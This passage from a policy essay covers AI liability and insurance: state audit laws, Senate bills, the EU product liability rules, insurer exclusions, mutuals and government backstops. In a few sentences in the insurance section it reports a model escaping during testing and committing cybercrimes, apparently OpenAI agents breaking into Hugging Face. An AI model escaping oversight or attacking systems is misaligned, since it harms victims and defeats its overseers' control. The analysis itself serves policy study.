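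The earlier safe harbour example suggests what California gained and lost by dropping immunity. In that example, a developer that expected to pay for all the harm from misuse gave up a $60 million precaution once certification made it immune, although the precaution would have prevented $120 million of harm. If an audit had only reduced the developer's expected share from 100% to 80%, the precaution would still have saved it $96 million in damages, more than its $60 million cost. The developer would have kept the precaution, and harm would have stayed at $80 million instead of rising to $200 million.

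Weak protection does little damage where liability is strong, but it may attract few developers where courts are more lenient. In the same example, a developer that expected to pay for 30% of the $300 million of harm joined to get immunity. Without immunity, it would join only if the audit also cut its share below 20%, because it would have to spend $50 million on the required precautions, which reduce the harm to $200 million.

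An audit can also help a plaintiff. A companion law, AB 1405, requires auditors to list in their reports how a company should fix any deficiencies they find, and to keep the reports for at least ten years. If a developer ignored a deficiency that later led to an injury, the report could become the plaintiff's best evidence. That risk would encourage developers to fix deficiencies, though some might decide it was safer not to commission an audit.

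Illinois removed that choice for large developers with SB 315. The yearly audits it requires may give victims some of the evidence they now lack, if courts let them see the results. California and Illinois have both moved away from immunity and now rely on auditors to find dangers and on ordinary tort law to make companies pay for harm.

### Bills in Congress

Two Senate bills from 2025 would move federal law in opposite directions. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced one of them, the AI LEAD Act, that September. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue in federal court over defective designs and missing warnings. The Garcia settlement left open whether AI systems are products, and the act would resolve that question. States could still adopt stricter rules.

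Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits when a doctor, lawyer or other professional uses their AI to serve a client. In return, developers would have to publish information about how their models work and where they fail, so that professionals can guard against mistakes. It is reasonable to expect this of a radiologist checking an image, but less reasonable when an AI agent acts before anyone can check its work.

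Neither bill has become law, and both will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes them first. Because Washington is reluctant to write new rules, the LEAD Act is a test of how far its support for liability goes. The bill would not create a regulator or require approval before release, but it would make developers' responsibility explicit.

### The European Union's new rules on defective software

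The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, defines software, including AI systems, as a product, which settles a question that the American bills leave open. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under rules from 1985, which were unclear about software, but an older product can count as new if it is substantially modified.

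The directive keeps strict liability for defective products, but a victim still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Judges decide whether a product was as safe as people are entitled to expect, taking into account its foreseeable uses and its ability to keep learning after release. A maker may also be liable for failing to provide a security update that was within its control.

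People harmed by complex products get help proving their claims. If a claimant has a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and if the maker does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. The developer can rebut these presumptions. If the Raine case were brought in Europe, the parents could therefore more easily obtain OpenAI's test records and explain how the model failed.

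In most member states, developers still have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. This could protect a developer whose model behaved in a way no researcher had anticipated. It would be harder to use for a danger the developer had already described in its own safety reports.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover purely financial losses or damage to property or data used only for business. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would mostly fall outside it, and so would a theft from a bank account that left nothing damaged. The directive also exempts free software that nobody supplies commercially, which may include some models that anyone can download.

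A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with some of those cases by letting courts presume, in fault-based claims, that a developer's breach of duty had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Victims whose losses fall outside the product rules must therefore rely on the fault laws of the 27 member states, which differ in what a claimant must prove.

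The revised directive bars makers from limiting their liability by contract and no longer lets member states cap a maker's total liability for injuries from identical products. That gives a rich developer more to lose. But the directive does not require makers to carry insurance, so a European who won a case against a company in Character's position could still collect very little.

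## What insurers charge for and refuse to cover

Insurance would give victims someone to collect from when a developer such as Character Technologies runs out of money. It can also put a price on risk before anyone gets hurt. An insurer loses money if it misjudges how careful a company is, so it has a reason to check.

### How a premium can reward care or discourage it

Suppose a business wants insurance for an AI agent that makes payments. If the agent has full access to the company's accounts, it has a 2% chance each year of causing other people a $10 million loss. Limiting its access would cut the chance to 0.5%. An underwriter, who decides whether an insurer will cover a risk and at what price, inspects the system. Leaving aside overheads and profit, the underwriter would charge $200,000 a year for full access and $50,000 for limited access. The business would save $150,000 a year by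 limiting access, even if no accident ever happened. The underwriter could also refuse to cover an agent with full access.

If the underwriter can't tell how much access the agent has, every business pays the same premium. Limiting access then saves the business nothing, so the cover creates moral hazard. Making the business pay the first $2 million of any loss would restore part of the incentive to limit access, worth $30,000 a year.

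A single price also drives away careful customers. If half the businesses limit access, the average expected loss is $125,000, more than twice the expected loss for a careful business. Some careful businesses will drop their cover, and the price will rise for the rest, a process economists call adverse selection.

Insurance has improved safety in some markets but not in others, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank. American fire insurers founded an association in 1896 that still drafts safety codes for state and local governments, and car insurers fund crash tests that have influenced car design. Insurers that covered companies against hacking did less to improve safety. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied that market, found that insurers competed on price and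 breadth of cover while enforcing their security requirements inconsistently. The insurers also routinely reimbursed ransoms, which may have helped finance the hackers.

### What insurers offered and refused in 2026

American insurers have been preparing to stop covering AI under ordinary business policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes the standard wording that most of them use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *The coverage gap*, from aicentral, explains that one version excludes claims for physical injury as well as for defamation and similar harms, while a narrower one leaves physical injury covered. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed excluding any claim that involved "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover merely because a plaintiff mentioned AI.

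Insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. State regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests by April. Insurers don't have to use the exclusions once they are approved, and Bloomberg Law describes the use so far as limited. AIG said it had no plans to use its own. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers that exclusions would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to seek cover elsewhere, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

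Most existing cover for AI is therefore "silent": the policy neither includes nor excludes it. A July 2026 report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, classed more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure as silent. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) says that researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI helped write the AIUC report, which describes these risks as largely unpriced. A business with silent cover pays the same premium whatever its agent can do, as in the example of moral hazard.

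An exclusion removes that moral hazard because the business bears its own losses again. But careful and careless businesses both lose their cover, so the exclusion creates no discount for precautions. It also puts losses on businesses that cannot inspect the models they use. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business customer at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a customer paid $100,000 in that period and an agent did $10 million of damage, the customer could usually recover at most $100,000 from OpenAI. The customer could demand a safer model next time, but CSIS reports that even large customers have little bargaining power because there are so few frontier developers.

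Some insurers sell specialist cover. Munich Re insures against errors by AI models for up to $50 million. AIUC has the same limit, and Armilla, a smaller firm, covers up to $25 million. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took less than seven hours to earn $50 million. Bloomberg Law found that some of these policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, which describes most frontier models.

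Developers can buy somewhat more insurance. OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for new AI risks in October 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that this much cover doesn't exist.

Lewin-Smith sells AI insurance, so he benefits if customers think it is scarce. Brokers such as Marsh and Aon, which also warn of a shortage, earn money by arranging cover. Some people in the industry told the Financial Times that AIUC's warnings were overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. Two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, expect fears of a shortage to prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market is growing.

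But Anthropic, a large buyer of insurance, has also warned investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI accident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Companies selling shares tend to list every risk they can think of, to protect themselves if investors later sue. However, RAND, a research institute that does not sell insurance, also finds in *How Insurers Are Responding to AI Risks* (2026) that businesses are adopting AI faster than they can insure it. The shortage of very large policies is probably real, although the best figure for a developer's cover is a year old.

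### Why the limits are low

Insurers usually rely on accidents happening independently. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay $10 million a year, and it will pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If all 1,000 customers instead use the same AI model, and there is a 1% chance a year that a single flaw triggers every claim, the expected payout is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by an AI provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

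Insurers also have few past claims to learn from, and those claims vary widely in size. Air Canada had to pay about 800 Canadian dollars after its chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a discount, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case.

Underwriters often can't see how a customer uses AI, either. Requiring customers to monitor their systems continuously might help, and Mondaq's *Why Continuous Monitoring Will Define AI Insurance* suggests that businesses that don't may face lower coverage limits or get no cover. Some safety measures make an underwriter's job harder. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to a vetted group because of the model's hacking abilities, so most insurers couldn't examine it. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that they could only "price uncertainty rather than risk".

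### When insurance makes companies safer

Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance improves safety only if something is already making companies too careless and the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that its cover creates.

He expects little benefit when a product harms its own users, because the maker already risks losing customers. The potential benefit is greatest for rare accidents that cause more than $100 million of harm to people who don't use the product. One example is a model that escapes during testing and commits several major cybercrimes, which is close to what OpenAI's agents later did at Hugging Face. Developers may do too little to prevent such accidents because they are racing for customers, because their founders are overconfident, or because an accident would damage the whole industry's reputation and not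 only their own.

Insurance could correct overconfidence by replacing the developer's estimate of a risk with the insurer's. If the developer in the worked example put the risk of an accident at 0.2% and the insurer put it at 2%, the insurer would base the premium on 2%. Insurers also tend to charge more when they are unsure of a risk, as Trout noted in his earlier paper on nuclear power.

Even if developers are too careless, an insurer may not make them safer. Competing insurers can win customers by relaxing their conditions, and each has a reason to let the others pay for safety research. Trout therefore prefers a single specialist insurer that covers a few large developers against catastrophes. This would avoid the price competition that weakened cyber insurance, but it would leave no rival to challenge a bad estimate or an excessive premium.

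Trout works for AIUC, although it did not fund this research. His argument relies mainly on economic theory, and he does not estimate how much insurance would improve AI safety. He cites a 2019 study of oil and gas drilling by the economist Judson Boomhower as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes where firms could not otherwise pay for the damage they do.

### How a rich developer can still be judgment-proof

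Trout also used developers' mid-2025 finances to assess which of them could pay an unexpected $20 billion in damages. He found that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft easily could, smaller start-ups probably could not, and OpenAI's position was unclear. He thought Anthropic might manage by raising more money. The $131 billion in cash that thezvi reported Anthropic had would now be enough, although the company has promised its suppliers far more than that.

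Even the largest developers could not pay for every harm they might do. Trout chose $20 billion because he thinks it is about the most that insurers could cover for one company. AIUC estimates that an AI catastrophe could do about $100 billion of direct damage. A developer with $131 billion could pay for that, but it could pay only 13% of a $1 trillion loss, so it would still be judgment-proof for the accidents that worry people most.

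Insurance would hardly change that, since another $20 billion of cover would raise the share only to 15%. American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, and they need it for hurricanes, car crashes and everything else they insure. Trout therefore doubts that insurance would make the largest developers much less judgment-proof. The case for insuring them depends on whether insurers would find dangers that the developers had missed or ignored.

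### An insurer owned by the developers

A mutual is an insurer that its customers own. Benjamin Franklin founded America's first fire insurance mutual in Philadelphia in 1752, and it encouraged people to build in brick, according to Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani, Trout and Kvist (2026) propose a similar mutual for frontier developers. It would enforce safety standards, have members review each other's incidents, and pay for shared research. The paper objects that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers instead of expert investigations of what went wrong.

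Suppose five developers each put $4 billion into a mutual insurer, and one of them causes an accident that uses up the whole $20 billion. The other four lose $16 billion, so they have good reason to insist on strict standards and to inspect each other. But the careless developer loses only its own $4 billion. If it raises its chance of such an accident by one percentage point, it adds $200 million to the mutual's expected losses and bears only $40 million of that. The mutual would therefore have to charge risky members more or refuse to cover them.

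Shared research is the most promising part of the plan. In an earlier example, a developer would not pay $100 million for a safety project worth $80 million to itself and $50 million to its rivals. If those gains came from avoiding accidents the mutual would otherwise pay for, the mutual could fund the project because its members would save $130 million in total.

Reviewing incidents could also prevent accidents. Two months before the break-in, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board, and engineers from another company might have recognised the danger. But victims' lawyers might demand to see the reviews, which would give members a reason not to report problems. Trump's adviser David Sacks has suggested that an insurer could deny cover to a company's executives by citing a safety issue that someone had reported internally. He thought this would give the White House accord some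 force, but it could also persuade executives to avoid putting safety concerns in writing.

All three authors work at AIUC, which insures AI agents and certifies them against its own safety standard. Dattani and Kvist co-founded the company, and Kvist used to work at Anthropic. A mutual would need underwriters and standards, so AIUC could profit from helping to run one. That is no reason to reject the plan, but buyers and regulators should want an independent assessment of how well AIUC's standard predicts accidents.

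Antitrust law could limit what a mutual does. A 1945 law exempts the business of insurance from federal antitrust rules where states regulate it, but the exemption does not protect boycotts, and courts read it narrowly. Members could probably share accident data to set premiums. Using the mutual to agree on when to release models would be harder to defend, because that also limits competition for customers. If the law required insurance and only the mutual sold it, five established developers could keep a newcomer out of the market by refusing to insure it.

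A mutual might also be too lenient. Its owners are the companies it inspects, and they could vote down a standard that slowed them all. Even a well-run mutual would count only the losses it might have to pay. In the worked example, the delay reduces expected harm by $1 billion but saves a mutual with $20 billion only $200 million. The mutual would not pay $500 million for the delay, because it is judgment-proof in the same way as a developer. Outside directors could help with the inspections, but the mutual's financial interest would not match the public's unless the pool held much more money.

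### Making insurance compulsory

A developer has no financial reason to insure against damage it could never pay for, so people who want insurance to protect the public usually want to make it compulsory. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that insurers would judge safety more honestly than auditors whom developers choose and pay, because an insurer loses its own money if it is wrong. That incentive helps, but cyber insurers had it too and often failed to make their customers secure.

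Compulsory cover would have to be very large to change the decision in the worked example. Suppose the developer with $20 billion in assets also had to buy $20 billion of insurance. Delaying would save it $200 million in its own expected losses and, if the premium equalled the insurer's expected payout, another $200 million in premiums. That $400 million is still $100 million less than the delay costs. The developer would wait only if the insurer charged more than one and a half times its expected payout.

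If governments required $20 billion of cover now, developers probably could not buy it, so the rule would amount to a ban unless they could put up the money another way. Requiring only $300 million would avoid that problem but achieve little, because a delay that cost a developer $500 million would save its insurer only $3 million. Even an insurer with the power to refuse cover would not insist on that delay. Trout prefers a narrow requirement for catastrophes, with high limits, to a broad one with low limits.

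OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered insuring themselves through captives, insurance companies that a business sets up and owns. A captive does not create moral hazard, because the developer still bears the loss. But no outsider judges the risk unless another insurer takes on part of it. Trout would therefore not let a developer meet the insurance requirement with a captive that it alone owned.

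Investors could supply some of the missing money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. If a developer issued $1 billion of bonds with a 2% yearly chance of such a disaster, investors would want at least $20 million a year in extra interest. They would want less if the developer showed that it had halved the risk. The money would be available before any accident, but investors would struggle as much as underwriters to judge how dangerous a model was.

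### Who would pay above the limit

Some losses would exceed anything that insurers or investors could cover. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three layers of cover: compulsory private insurance, then an industry-run pool, then federal reinsurance for the most extreme events. The AIUC report suggests about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. CSIS also prefers a layered approach, similar to the nuclear scheme, to one like the American terrorism insurance programme, in which a federal guarantee supports private insurers. The AIUC report describes that programme as a subsidy in practice and cites evidence that it has caused moral hazard.

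How a government backstop affects a developer's care depends on how much the developer loses before taxpayers start to pay. The table applies four arrangements to the worked example, in which the accident costs $100 billion and the delay costs $500 million. In the layered schemes, five developers contribute equally to a $20 billion pool, private premiums match the risk, and each developer's liability ends once it has paid its contribution.

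| Arrangement | Who bears the $100 billion loss | What the developer saves by delaying | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backstop | Developer $20 billion, victims $80 billion | $200 million | Releases |
| Government pays once the developer has lost everything | Developer $20 billion, taxpayers $80 billion | $200 million | Releases |
| Layers, with a free government guarantee | Insurers $0.5 billion, five developers $20 billion, taxpayers $79.5 billion | $45 million | Releases |
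| Layers, with a government premium that matches the risk | Insurers $0.5 billion, five developers $20 billion, government $79.5 billion | $840 million | Delays |

A backstop that starts only after the developer has lost everything compensates victims without making the developer less careful. Under the free layered guarantee, however, the developer saves less than a quarter as much by delaying as it would with no backstop, because it can lose only its $4 billion share of the pool. A free guarantee can change what developers do long before anyone claims on it. CSIS argues that a backstop would cost nothing if no catastrophe happened, but this is true only of the payments. In the example, the guarantee is worth about $1.6 billion to the industry and to potential victims if the developer releases now.

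Trout has proposed that the government charge for insuring disasters that private insurers won't cover, and spend part of the money on safety. He recognises that such a premium would work like a Pigouvian tax, so officials would have the same difficulty measuring the risk. They might also face pressure from developers to keep the premium low.

CSIS proposes that licensed private inspectors supply some of the missing information, and that the backstop be delayed until there is better data on accidents. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this inspection model, paid for the paper, which is mainly concerned with helping businesses adopt AI. CSIS treats a lack of insurance as a barrier to remove, but some activities may be uninsurable because they are too dangerous, and a subsidised guarantee would help them go ahead.

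Congress would also have to define which events the backstop covered. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought until 2024 over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion of losses. An AI accident could raise similar disputes, such as whether 5,000 claims came from one flaw in a model or from careless use by 5,000 businesses.

Taxpayers might still pay if the government refused to create a backstop. Congress might compensate victims after a disaster, or bail out a developer that too many businesses relied on. Trout points out that expecting such help can make a company less careful, even if no law promises it. If the government charged developers for a backstop in advance, those that already expect a free bailout would have more reason to be careful.
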